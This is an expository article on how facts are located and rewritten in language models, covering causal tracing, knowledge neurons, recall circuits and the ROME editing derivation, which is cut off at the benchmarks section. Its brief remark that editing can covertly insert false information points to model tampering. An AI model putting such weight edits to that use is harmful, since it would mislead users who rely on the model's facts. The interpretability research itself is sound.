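# Locating and editing knowledge in language models: from encyclopedic facts to physical and social concepts

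## What a transformer computes, and what counts as a stored fact

A language model is a neural network that takes in a piece of text and returns a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. Its behaviour depends on its weights, millions or billions of numbers that training gradually adjusts to make the words that actually come next in the training text more probable. In the process, the weights come to encode a good deal of information about the world. For example, GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights that OpenAI released in 2019, should continue "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", although nobody programmed that fact into it.

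Knowledge editing is the attempt to change one such fact by directly altering some of the model's weights, for example so that the model places the Space Needle in Paris but otherwise behaves as before. The Space Needle prompt comes from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), which much of the later research builds on. The paper represents a fact as a *fact triple* of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, located in, Seattle). The prompt supplies the subject and relation, and the model must supply the object. This format is convenient because there is usually one right object, so the answer is easy to check and replace.

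### From the prompt to "Seattle"

The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers, that reflects both the token and its position in the text. If every word is one token, the example has six tokens: The, Space, Needle, is, in, downtown. All six vectors pass through the same stack of layers. The vector for one token after one layer is called a hidden state, so a single run produces a grid of hidden states with a column for each token and a row for each layer.

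A layer does not overwrite the hidden state. It adds to it. For any one token, with h(l) as its hidden state after layer l,

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

where a(l) comes from the layer's attention and m(l) from its MLP (short for multilayer perceptron).

Attention is the only part of the model that moves information from one token to another. In GPT-type models, it computes a weighted sum of vectors from the current token and the earlier ones, with weights that depend on what the tokens contain. The hidden states at "Needle" therefore depend only on "The Space Needle", so anything the model adds there about the Space Needle is unaffected by "is in downtown". The hidden states at "downtown" can depend on the whole prompt.

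The MLP layer processes each token separately, with two weight matrices:

m(l) = W_proj · σ( W_fc · γ( a(l) + h(l−1) ) )

First, γ rescales the incoming vector. The matrix W_fc then maps it to a much longer vector, the nonlinear function σ suppresses many of the entries, and the matrix W_proj, which Meng and colleagues edit, maps the result back to the length of a hidden state. Newer models vary this design. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Llama 3 uses gated MLPs, in which one vector multiplies another entry by entry, and DeepSeek-V3 uses a mixture of experts, in which each token goes through only a few of many MLPs. The founding experiments used the classical two-matrix version.

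Since every layer only adds, the final hidden state equals the starting vector plus the sum of all the attention and MLP contributions on the way. This is a large part of why transformers lend themselves to dissection: one can ask of each contribution separately how much it did for the answer. After the last layer the model takes the final hidden state at "downtown", computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. A contribution that pushes the hidden state in the direction of "Seattle" raises the score of "Seattle", whichever layer it came from. (Strictly, the model also normalises the hidden states. For a fixed input, Barez and colleagues explain, this amounts roughly to rescaling all contributions together.)

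### Output, activation, weights

Saying that GPT-2 XL "knows" where the Space Needle is can mean that the model outputs "Seattle", that an activation carries the information on the way to the output, or that the weights store the fact, so that the model can produce it in run after run. An activation is any value the network computes during a run, such as a hidden state, so it depends on the prompt, while the weights stay the same from one prompt to the next.

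Adding an invented news item before the prompt, saying that engineers have moved the Space Needle to Paris, may well lead the model to continue with "Paris". The news item changes the activations and the output but not the weights, and without it the answer goes back to "Seattle". *Complementary Roles of Activation and Parametric Memory in Few-Shot Learning* (2026) distinguishes activation memory, which comes from text in the prompt, from parametric memory, which is stored in the weights.

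The opposite case is a fact that the weights encode but the model fails to output. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as encoded if a model, given the original passage up to the point where the answer appears, could complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact at least once. It counted the fact as recalled only if the model correctly answered all four questions asked without the passage. Two of these were reversed, for example asking which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club instead of where Oasis played its first gig. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95–98% of the facts but, without reasoning before the answer, failed to recall 25–33%. An ordinary quiz cannot distinguish these failures from facts that the models never encoded.

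Their test of encoding is still a test of behaviour. The passage does not contain the answer, so a success is good evidence that the weights hold something sufficient to produce it. A failure is less informative, because the fact might be missing or the cue might be poor. Neither result indicates where in the weights the fact might be.

Activations can also hold information that does not appear in the output. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) put about 1,700 questions to three open models and drew 1,000 answers to each question. They then trained a linear classifier, which scores an answer by a weighted sum of the entries of a hidden state, to separate right answers from wrong ones. They trained it on separate questions so that it could not simply learn the test answers. For 9% of the questions, the model never produced the right answer in 1,000 attempts, but the classifier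 ranked it above every wrong one after the researchers added it to the list by hand.

Researchers call such a classifier a probe. Probes can show that information is present in an activation but not that the model uses it, which is a well-known weakness. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) shows this with a small network in which a probe finds information that, by construction, plays no causal role. Similarly, if a unit copied part of the input but had outgoing weights that were all zero, a probe could read the copied information perfectly even though the unit had no effect on the output.

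A right answer also does not show how the model arrived at it. Barez and colleagues stress that two models with identical inputs and outputs may run quite different computations, one robust and the other a brittle shortcut. The model might answer "Seattle" because of something tied specifically to the Space Needle, or because "Seattle" tends to appear in sentences with these words. Testing more prompts can make the shortcut a less likely explanation, but it cannot show which parts of the network produced the answer.

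### Restoring, ablating, editing

Researchers can test what affects a model's answer by changing something inside the network and observing the result. For example, they can damage the prompt so that the model no longer gives the original answer, "Seattle", then restore a single activation to its value from an undamaged run. If the model answers "Seattle" again, restoring that activation was sufficient to recover the answer in this setting. Causal tracing is a systematic version of this procedure.

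Ablation switches off a component in an otherwise normal run to see what the model can no longer do. The simplest method sets the component's output to zero; others substitute its average, a random value, or its value from another input. If the answer disappears, this suggests the component was necessary for it, but removing almost any large piece of a network does some harm. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) therefore compare each ablation with one that removes the same number and kind of components chosen at random.

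Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, combine ablation and restoring on individual facts. Take (France, capital-of, Paris). They searched for a small set of attention heads (the parallel units that make up a layer's attention) and MLP neurons (the individual entries of the long vector inside an MLP) with these properties:

- With the set ablated, the model fails on "What is the capital of France?".
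- With "France" blanked out of the question and the set's activations restored from a normal run, "Paris" returns.
- Neither intervention affects other countries' capitals, or the same fact in another format, such as "Is Paris the capital of France?".

They found such sets. For facts about official languages in the 7-billion-weight model OLMo-2, ablating a set cut accuracy on the targeted fact and format by 29–89%, depending on the format, and by no more than 8% elsewhere. Restoring a set recovered at least 69% of the accuracy lost when the prompt was damaged.

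If a stored fact were one entry in a database, disabling the model's answer to the open question should also disable its answer to the yes/no question. The training history of a related model also counts against a single entry. Elhelo and colleagues checked 1,031 pairs of fact and format in which the fact should already have been available if all formats drew on a common store, and in 47.9% of them it was not. The search rewarded sets of parts specific to one format, so it shows that such parts exist but not that formats share nothing. The researchers found partial overlap, most of all for multiple-choice and similar formats. Still, the statement "the weights store the fact" has to be read loosely. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) defends the word "store" in a technical sense, since the weights do encode information about the training text, but adds that very little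 is known about how they hold any specific item.

A behaviour usually depends on several model components working together. These components and the connections between them are called a *circuit*. In the standard example, a model given the text A B C A B tends to predict C. In small transformers, two attention heads are enough for this. The first copies information about each token to the position after it, and the second uses that information to find what followed B last time. Circuits for more complex behaviour are less clear-cut. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically explains 60–80% of the variance in the behaviour.

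A circuit found for one behaviour may also fail to be specific to it. Li and Subramani extracted circuits for six tasks in five models. When they built the circuits from attention heads and whole MLP layers, ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the circuits of other tasks (5.4 points with a second method of finding circuits). Circuits of individual neurons were far more specific, but they hardly recurred from one example of a task to the next. So a claim to have found a circuit "for" some kind of knowledge means little without a comparison with other kinds.

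Restoring and the usual forms of ablation act on activations. Editing changes the weights, and the change persists in every later run, which makes editing the most direct test of a claim about storage. If a theory of how an MLP layer stores facts is right, it should be possible to calculate a change to the layer that replaces Seattle with Paris, still works when the question is reworded, and doesn't alter the model's answers about other landmarks. Meng and colleagues present their editing method as a tool for understanding storage, not as a practical way of maintaining a large model. Even a successful edit would leave the explanation incomplete, because knowing where knowledge resides does not explain how the model accesses it to answer a question, as *From Parameters to Answers* (2026) observes.

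### Why edit at all

Practical reasons for editing soon followed. Models contain errors, and facts go out of date. Retraining can fix both, but it takes large datasets, a great deal of computing power and access to the training pipeline, even to correct a single fact. An edit changes a few matrices, and Meng and colleagues mention that this could save energy.

Putting the correction in the prompt takes less work than editing the weights. *Dynamic Retriever for In-Context Knowledge Editing via Policy Optimization* (2025) describes adding short demonstrations to the question, such as a statement that Brazil's national language has been changed to Spanish and another that Canada's official language is still English. This requires no access to the weights and is easy to undo, but the correction applies only while the text is in the prompt. Barez and colleagues point out in their survey that models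 follow instructions less reliably in long conversations, and that an attacker who gets around the prompt can still use the original, uncorrected model. They also discuss steering, which leaves the weights unchanged and adds a chosen vector to the hidden states during a run. They rate steering as more effective at present than knowledge editing, though a vector that works on one task often does worse on related ones.

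An edit has the advantage over these of being permanent, but its permanence is also a danger. A method that can correct false information in a model can also insert it, and more precise edits are harder for others to notice.

Meng and colleagues developed their methods on facts about named entities, and did not investigate logical, spatial or numerical knowledge. In *Elements of World Knowledge (EWOK)*, a test of what language models understand about everyday situations, Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues (2024) asked whether such research could extend to basic physical and social concepts, such as left and right or helping and hindering. It is still unknown whether a method that can make a model place the Space Needle in Paris can also find what the model has learned about "left", or change it.

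## Locating a fact: causal tracing and the steps of recall

Before Meng and colleagues looked for where GPT-2 XL recalls facts, they already suspected the MLP layers. These layers hold about two-thirds of a transformer's weights, and experiments on smaller models had suggested that they work as a memory from which the model retrieves information.

### MLP layers as key-value memories

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, read the MLP formula as a sum over neurons. Leaving out the rescaling step, the output for an incoming vector x is

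MLP(x) = Σᵢ σ(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

where kᵢ is the i-th row of W_fc and vᵢ the i-th column of W_proj. The product x · kᵢ is large when the input resembles the pattern kᵢ, and the layer then adds a large multiple of vᵢ to the hidden state. Each neuron thus acts like one entry in a memory, with kᵢ as the key that selects the entry and vᵢ as the value it returns. (Meng and colleagues, and the editing research that follows them, use the words for a whole layer instead: the key is the full vector that enters W_proj, and the value is the vector that comes out.)

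This algebra holds for untrained networks as well as trained ones, so it doesn't show what training puts into the keys and values. Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, with 4,096 neurons in each layer. They picked 160 keys at random, ten per layer, and retrieved the 25 pieces of training text that activated each key most strongly. Graduate students then looked for patterns in these texts and found at least one for every key. Keys in the lower layers generally responded to wording and those in the upper layers to topics. For example, one key in layer 1 responded to text ending in "substitutes", while one in layer 16 responded to passages that were about television shows but shared little wording.

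To test the values, they turned each vᵢ into a ranking of the vocabulary, just as the model does with its final hidden state. They then compared the top-ranked word with the word that actually came next in the text that activated the key most. In layers 1–10 the two almost never agreed. In the upper layers they agreed for up to 3.5% of neurons, which is a small minority but thousands of times the chance rate of 0.0004%. A typical input activated 10–50% of a layer's neurons, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top-ranked next word differed from that of every neuron in it. The results support the comparison with a memory, but they did not look for individual facts, and the results give little reason to expect each fact to be stored in a single neuron.

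### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, did look for individual facts. They used BERT, a 12-layer model that fills in a blank after reading the words on both sides of it, as in "The capital of Ireland is ___". Let P(w) be the probability of "Dublin" when a given MLP neuron at the blank has activation w, and let w̄ be the neuron's normal activation. Its score is

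w̄ ∫₀¹ P′(αw̄) dα = P(w̄) − P(0)

The integral adds up the effect of gradually raising the neuron's activation from zero to its normal level. It equals how much the probability of "Dublin" would fall if the neuron were set to zero. The researchers approximated the integral in 20 steps.

A neuron might score highly because it processes grammar, or because it makes city names in general more likely. Dai and colleagues therefore worded each fact in about nine ways on average and kept only the neurons that scored highly on most of the wordings. This left about four "knowledge neurons" per fact, mostly in the top layers. The number is small partly because they tuned the cut-off until the average fell between two and five.

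Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Making the same changes to neurons chosen only for being highly active had almost no effect. The suppression result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the score already selects neurons whose removal lowers the probability. A test on web text is more independent of the score. The neurons for a fact had an average activation of 0.485 on sentences that mentioned both entities, such as Ireland and Dublin, with the answer blanked out, and 0.019 on sentences collected for the first entity alone.

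A 29% drop still leaves most of the probability in place, so a handful of neurons cannot be the only place where BERT stores the fact. Pairs of facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, compared with 0.09 for pairs with different relations, which suggests that some of these neurons are tied more to the relation than to the particular fact. The search covered only MLP neurons at the position of the blank, so it could not have found contributions from attention or from the tokens that name the subject.

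### The three runs of causal tracing

Causal tracing covers every token and every layer. Meng and colleagues run the model on the same prompt three times:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the researchers save every hidden state.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the starting vectors of the tokens that name the subject. The noise is large, with a standard deviation three times that of the token vectors themselves. The rest of the prompt stays intact, so the model still receives "is in downtown" but has lost much of the information about what is there.
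3. In the corrupted run with restoration, they add the same noise but put back one hidden state from the clean run, at one token and one layer. The model computes everything after that point in the normal way.

If P(o) is the probability of the correct object, the *total effect* is the damage done by the noise, and the *indirect effect* of a hidden state is the part of P(o) that returns when the researchers restore it:

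total effect = P_clean(o) − P_corrupted(o)

indirect effect = P_restored(o) − P_corrupted(o)

The following probabilities for "Seattle" are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Run | Probability of "Seattle" (invented) | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.70 | |
| Corrupted | 0.10 | total: 0.60 |
| Corrupted, "Needle" restored at layer 15 | 0.40 | indirect: 0.30 |
| Corrupted, "in" restored at layer 15 | 0.12 | indirect: 0.02 |
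| Corrupted, "downtown" restored at the last layer | 0.70 | indirect: 0.60 |

In this example, restoring the state at "Needle" recovers half of what the noise destroyed, although the noise still affects everything else. Restoring the state at "in" recovers almost nothing. The last row would show the same recovery for any prompt, because the model computes its answer from the state in that row alone. Indirect effects do not add up to the total effect, because the state at "Needle" after layer 15 feeds into the one after layer 16, and restoring either brings back much of the same information.

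### What tracing found in GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues repeated this for every token and layer on 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL got right, using ten noise samples per fact. The correct answer's probability averaged 27.0% in the clean runs and about 8.5% in the corrupted runs, an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points.

Hidden states had a strong effect in two places. One was the final token in the last layers, where the effect was necessarily strong. The other, which was surprising, was the last token of the subject ("Needle" in the example) in the middle layers, where the average indirect effect peaked at 8.7 points at layer 15 of 48. This is the first token at which the model has processed the whole name.

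Each hidden state accumulates the outputs of earlier layers, so a peak at layer 15 does not mean that layer 15 supplied the fact. Meng and colleagues therefore restored the outputs of MLP layers and attention layers separately, instead of restoring whole hidden states. At the last subject token, the effect peaked at 6.6 points for MLP layers and 1.6 for attention layers. Attention had the larger effect at the end of the prompt.

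They then tested whether the effect depends on the MLP layers at this token. They restored a hidden state at the last subject token as before, but held the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values, so that no later MLP layer could respond to the restored state. To continue the invented example, suppose that restoring "Needle" at layer 5 normally raises the probability of "Seattle" from 0.10 to 0.35. With the MLP layers severed in this way, it might reach only 0.12. At layer 25, severing them might make hardly any difference. In GPT-2 XL, low-layer states lost their effect without later MLP activity, while high-layer states kept most of theirs. Severing attention produced no such difference between low and high layers. This suggests that the low-layer state identifies the subject, the middle MLP layers add information about it, and the higher-layer state already contains the result.

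From this, Meng and colleagues hypothesized that the model recalls facts about a subject in its middle MLP layers while it processes the last token of the subject's name, and that attention in higher layers then copies the information to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any given fact equally well. Tracing cannot show whether this is true, so they tested it by rewriting the weights of a single layer with their editing method, ROME.

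The averages hide considerable variation between facts. When the researchers picked the best layer at the last subject token separately for each fact, the probability rose to 19.5% on average, an effect of about 11 points, so the peak falls at different depths for different facts. It can also fall on a different token. For the maker of Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows", and for the place where Madame de Montesson died, it was "Madame", which suggests that the model was guessing from the title. In such a case, the trace locates a cue, and the answer may not come from any stored fact about the person.

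### From the subject to the end of the prompt

Tracing shows which states carry enough information to bring back an answer, but it reveals less about how the information travels. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied this question in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. They used a method they call attention knockout, in which they stopped the final token from attending to chosen earlier tokens over several adjacent layers and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. Since only attention moves information between tokens, a large fall means that important information was moving between those tokens at those layers.

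Blocking the words outside the subject cut the probability by 35–45%, while blocking the subject cut it by up to 60%, but in later layers. The model therefore passes on the relation first and information from the subject afterwards. Further experiments showed what happens before and after these transfers, revealing a three-step circuit.

**Enrichment.** The early MLP layers add many attributes of the subject to the hidden state at its last token, without any information about which one the prompt will request. The researchers converted this hidden state into a ranking of the vocabulary. For "Iron Man" at layer 40, the top words included "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark". Nearly half of the top 50 words for a typical subject also appeared in Wikipedia passages about it. Cancelling ten early MLP layers reduced this share by about 88%, while cancelling attention reduced it by less than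 30%.

Attention carries information about the relation from words such as "is owned by" to the final token. The final token's representation then works like a query.

**Extraction.** Attention heads in the upper layers combine the query with the enriched subject and write the requested attribute into the final token. The model's answer was already the top-ranked word in the output of at least one attention layer for 68.2% of the prompts, and in the output of at least one MLP layer for 31.3%.

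Extraction involves more than copying. When it happened, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's own hidden state, so the attention layer must have raised it above many other candidates. In 30.2% of cases in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, the researchers found an attention head whose own weights linked a token of the subject to the answer. Some of the association therefore seems to lie in the attention weights, which complicates Meng and colleagues' hypothesis that attention moves information retrieved by MLP layers. However, reading hidden states through the vocabulary is approximate, particularly in early layers.

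Experiments on newer models support the order of events. Agarwal (2026), in *Relation Before Entity*, copied the hidden state at the final token from one prompt into another. Suppose the receiving prompt asks for the capital of France and the donor asks for the language of Japan. A copy from the middle layers tends to produce "French", because it carries over the relation but not the country. A copy from the late layers tends to produce "Japanese". In four models from the Llama, Qwen and Phi families, the relation took control of the final token 10–16 layers before the entity did. A stricter threshold for control shrinks the gap to 4–10 layers but doesn't change the order.

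Agarwal also ruled out the possibility that the model identifies the entity late. Copying the hidden state at the entity's token switched the answer in 90–100% of cases even in early layers, where copying the final token's hidden state almost never did. The information is therefore present at the entity's token early on and reaches the final token only in later layers.

The three-step account is harder to apply to facts that change with time, because the subject and relation no longer determine one answer. For example, Cristiano Ronaldo played for Real Madrid in 2010 and for Juventus in 2020. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026) puts the year at the start of the prompt and applies knockout to four models with 7–8 billion weights. It finds that the year enters by two routes. In the early to middle layers, the subject's tokens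 attend to the year, so the state at "Ronaldo" comes to favour the club of that year. From the middle layers on, the final token also attends to the year directly.

To check the route through the subject, Niwa and colleagues copied the subject's hidden state from a prompt about one year into the same prompt about another. This made the answer for the first year more likely and the answer for the second year less likely, and hardly affected the answers for other years. A general signal for the year, such as "2020", estimated from other subjects, recovered at most about a quarter of the effect. The models use both routes on most questions, and the contributions of the two routes add up. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise describes recall as the combined effect of several mechanisms that each add support for the answer.

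### Mapping the whole circuit

The three steps describe what each kind of component does. In *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) looked for the particular heads and layers that take part. They represented GPT-2 Medium as a graph, with an attention head or MLP layer at each node and a connection wherever one component feeds another. They set each connection to zero in turn and removed it if the probability of the answer barely fell. The remaining "knowledge circuit" contained less than 10% of the original graph.

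Its attention heads include mover heads, which attend from the last token to the subject and carry information forward, and relation heads, which attend to the words for the relation. Their roles correspond well to the steps Geva and colleagues had described the year before.

Yao and colleagues then ran the circuits alone. On the facts used to build them, the right answer was among the top ten words 73% of the time, against 98% for the full model. On other facts with the same relations, random circuits of equal size scored zero, the full model scored 44%, and the circuits scored 47%. The researchers suggest that the removed components had been adding noise. Results for single relations vary widely. The circuit for a country's language raised the score on new facts from 16% to 75%, but the circuit for the colour of a fruit's inside, one of three commonsense relations they tried, lowered it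 from 93% to 13%. Because a circuit built on some facts often works for others, it seems to capture the components the model uses to answer a type of question, but it does not show where the model stores each answer.

Explaining recall in finer detail has proved difficult. In *Fact Finding* (2023), Nanda and colleagues tried to reverse-engineer the lookup neuron by neuron. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, credit them with identifying a step before enrichment, in which early attention layers combine the separate tokens of a name at its last token. This step matters because neither "Space" nor "Needle" identifies the landmark on its own. Hochman and colleagues also cite several other attempts, but still describe the precise mechanics of retrieval as unclear.

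Questions that combine two facts can reveal a model's intermediate results. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how a model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They drew attribution graphs, which break the computation for one prompt into features and estimate how much each feature contributes to later features and to the answer. The features came from cross-layer transcoders, which are additional networks trained to imitate the model's MLP layers with features that are easier to interpret. The imitation is never exact, so part of the original computation is left in an error term that nobody can interpret.

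In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the study on Llama 3.1 8B using the model's own MLP neurons. Their method picked out 257 neurons for the Dallas question. From these, they hand-selected 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, which fell into the same groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found: "Dallas", "Texas", "state", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of another state. In most of the 50 questions of this kind, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

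This is good evidence that the model works out "Texas" as a step towards "Austin", without writing it down, but weaker evidence about how it stores either fact. Selecting 23 of the 257 neurons by their descriptions favours those that fit this explanation. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Steering the "state" group did not change the top answer.

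### Noise, windows and backup components

The method used to damage the prompt affects how clearly tracing picks out the middle MLP layers. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, repeated the GPT-2 XL experiment on 145 pairs of prompts, but replaced the subject with a similar one, such as the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum, instead of adding noise. The peak in the MLP layers was two to five times higher with noise than with replacement, and with replacement the clear bump around layer 16 largely disappeared.

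They suspect that noise makes inputs so unlike the training data that the model's components stop working normally. Their evidence comes from a different task, in which GPT-2 Small completes sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". One attention head normally helps by detecting that "John" has occurred twice. Under noise, the head mostly stopped doing this, and tracing wrongly scored it as harmful. Meng and colleagues had checked that their results held under other kinds of noise, but those checks could not reveal a problem common to all noise.

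The kind of damage affects what restoration measures, however. The Colosseum is also a famous landmark in a European capital, so the replaced prompt keeps everything the two buildings have in common, and restoration measures only the effect of what distinguishes Paris from Rome. Noise also removes the shared information, which may explain part of the difference between the results. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacement but do not dismiss the findings from noise. On some arithmetic tasks, they found sharper peaks with replacement.

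They also advise measuring the difference between the scores of the right and wrong answers, rather than the probability of the right answer alone. In a damaged run that probability may already be close to zero, so components that would lower it further are easy to miss.

Causal tracing also has limited resolution. Restoring the output of one MLP layer had almost no effect in GPT-2 XL, so Meng and colleagues restored ten adjacent layers at once, and the peak effect of 6.6 points comes from one such window. Zhang and Nanda found that windows give a more sharply localized picture than the sum of the effects of single layers. Restoring a window can reveal layers that work only in combination, but it does not show which of them matter, so the finding supports no location more exact than somewhere in the middle MLP layers.

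Where models recall facts may also differ between model families. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated causal tracing on 17 models. The GPT and Llama models showed the familiar peak in early MLP layers. In the Qwen models, and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, the strongest effects at the last subject token came from early attention layers. But severing those attention layers hardly reduced the effect, contradicting the tracing result. They concluded that severing does not suppress attention properly, so they deleted the outputs of attention or MLP layers outright, and the results again pointed to attention.

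They interpret this as storage of facts in attention, but the deletion test alone cannot distinguish a component that stores the fact from one that passes the name to the MLP layers. If early attention gathers the tokens of a name, deleting it leaves the MLP layers with nothing to look up, wherever the facts are stored. Meng and colleagues had already seen more early attention at the last subject token in GPT-J and in GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion weights, and they thought models with fewer layers might need to read the name within just one or two layers.

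Redundancy is the biggest problem for tests that remove part of a model. If a researcher disables one attention head and another takes over, the model still gives the same answer and the disabled head looks unimportant. Hochman and colleagues cite two earlier findings of this kind: "backup heads", which do the work of other heads only when those heads are disrupted, and the "hydra effect", in which ablating one component activates redundant ones.

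Their own study measures the redundancy for 2,000 facts in each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. For a prompt such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they first copied the hidden states at the name from one layer into all later layers, which prevented any further processing there. They looked for the earliest layer at which the answer "German" survived this. Across the facts, it was on average around layer 5 of 32 in Llama and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen. They then searched for a minimal set of layers up to that point that preserved the answer. Merkel's hidden state passed only through the chosen layers, and the others received the states for Bill Gates. Most facts needed several layers, which were often not adjacent. In Llama, 33% of the sets skipped at least one layer, and in Qwen 79% did.

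When the researchers extended the search to later layers, they found a different set of layers that also produced the right answer for 80% of facts in Llama and 83% in Qwen. These alternative paths were longer and ended much deeper, around layers 14 and 18. The search may have missed other paths because it was greedy, taking the longest possible jump at each step.

The fact also doesn't always end up in one hidden state that the rest of the model can use. When Hochman and colleagues kept only the finished state at the name and replaced all the earlier ones, Llama no longer gave the right answer in 44.5% of cases. Later tokens evidently pick up information from the name at several layers.

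It is unclear whether models ever use the alternative paths when nobody interferes. Hochman and colleagues allow that these paths may be leftovers from training. Either way, a layer may play a part in recall even if ablating it leaves the answer intact, and restoring a layer can bring the answer back even if the fact is also stored elsewhere. An edit to one layer might therefore leave the old answer available by another path.

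## Rewriting a fact: ROME, MEMIT and their successors

Meng and colleagues tested their hypothesis about recall with ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). ROME changes only W_proj, the second matrix of a single MLP layer. For GPT-2 XL, they chose layer 18, near the middle of the range of layers they had identified by causal tracing.

### The smallest change that adds a fact

ROME treats W_proj as a linear associative memory, a model of memory that dates from 1972. In this model, a matrix W stores a value v under a key k if Wk ≈ v. ROME assumes that training has found the W that minimizes the total squared error ‖WK − V‖², where the columns of K are all the keys the layer already handles and the columns of V are their values.

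An edit adds one pair, (k\*, v\*). Here k\* is the key for "Space Needle" and v\* is a value that leads the model to answer "Paris". The new matrix W′ should return v\* exactly and otherwise fit the old pairs as well as possible:

minimize ‖W′K − V‖² subject to W′k\* = v\*

Lagrange multipliers solve this problem. Put the multipliers in a vector Λ and set the derivative with respect to W′ to zero:

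W′KKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk\*ᵀ

The original matrix satisfies the same equation without the last term, WKKᵀ = VKᵀ. Subtracting this, and writing C for KKᵀ, gives

(W′ − W)C = Λk\*ᵀ

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

Substituting W′ into the constraint then gives

Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The numerator is the difference between the new value and the old matrix's output for the same key. The change to W is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank one, which gives the method its name.

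The formula no longer contains V, which is convenient because nobody has a list of the pairs that training stored. C depends only on the keys. Meng and colleagues estimate it from 100,000 keys, which they collected by running the model on Wikipedia text and using every token, not only names. It also matters little whether training found the best possible W, because an editing method designed only to preserve the layer's current outputs would lead to the same formula.

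Up to a constant factor, C is the (uncentered) covariance of the keys, which measures how strongly typical keys point in each direction. To see its effect in two dimensions, let W be the identity matrix, so every key returns itself, and let C = diag(4, 1), so keys along the first axis are common and keys along the second are rare. The edit maps k\* = (1, 1) to v\* = (1, 3).

- C⁻¹k\* = (0.25, 1), and its product with k\* is 1.25.
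- The gap v\* − Wk\* is (0, 2), so Λ = (0, 2)/1.25 = (0, 1.6).
- The update leaves the first row of W alone and adds 1.6 × (0.25, 1) = (0.4, 1.6) to the second.

The new W has rows (1, 0) and (0.4, 2.6), and multiplying it by (1, 1) gives (1, 3), as required. The common key (1, 0) used to return (1, 0) and now returns (1, 0.4), a shift of 0.4. The rare key (0, 1) shifts by 1.6. If C were the identity matrix, both would shift by 1. Weighting each squared shift by how common the key is, ROME's total damage is 4 × 0.4² + 1.6² = 3.2, against 4 + 1 = 5 with the identity. The formula reduces the total by concentrating the change in directions the layer seldom uses, which is a good tradeoff as long as those directions hold nothing important.

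### Choosing the key and the value

To obtain k\*, Meng and colleagues run the model on text that ends with the subject and take the vector entering W_proj at the subject's last token. This vector depends somewhat on the words before the subject, so they put short random texts generated by the model in front of the subject and average the resulting vectors. The paper gives the number of these prefixes as 50 in one place and 20 in another. Without prefixes, the overall score on their main benchmark fell from 89.2 to 86.1.

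There is no formula for v\*, so ROME searches for it. It replaces the MLP's output at the last subject token with a trial vector z, leaves all the weights as they are, and adjusts z by gradient descent to reduce

L(z) = average of −log P_z("Paris" | prefix + prompt) + λ · KL( P_z ‖ P )

The average is over the random prefixes. P_z is the model's predictions with z in place, P is the untouched model's predictions, and λ is the weight of the second term. The KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, here the predictions with and without z for what follows "The Space Needle is a".

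That second term guards against what Meng and colleagues call essence drift, in which a vector might produce "Paris" by making the model treat the Space Needle as a different kind of thing. When they used a form of fine-tuning to make GPT-2 XL place Liberty Island in Scotland, the model described the island as a university campus. ROME reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. After an edit that made Microsoft the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, one continuation described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office.

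The search takes at most 20 steps, and a whole edit takes about two seconds. Since k\* represents only the subject, the relation affects only v\*. This causes difficulty when changing two facts about the same subject.

### zsRE and CounterFact

Three measures of an edit have become standard. *Efficacy* is success on the prompt used for the edit, *generalization* is success on rewordings of that prompt, and *specificity* is the degree to which other facts stay unchanged.

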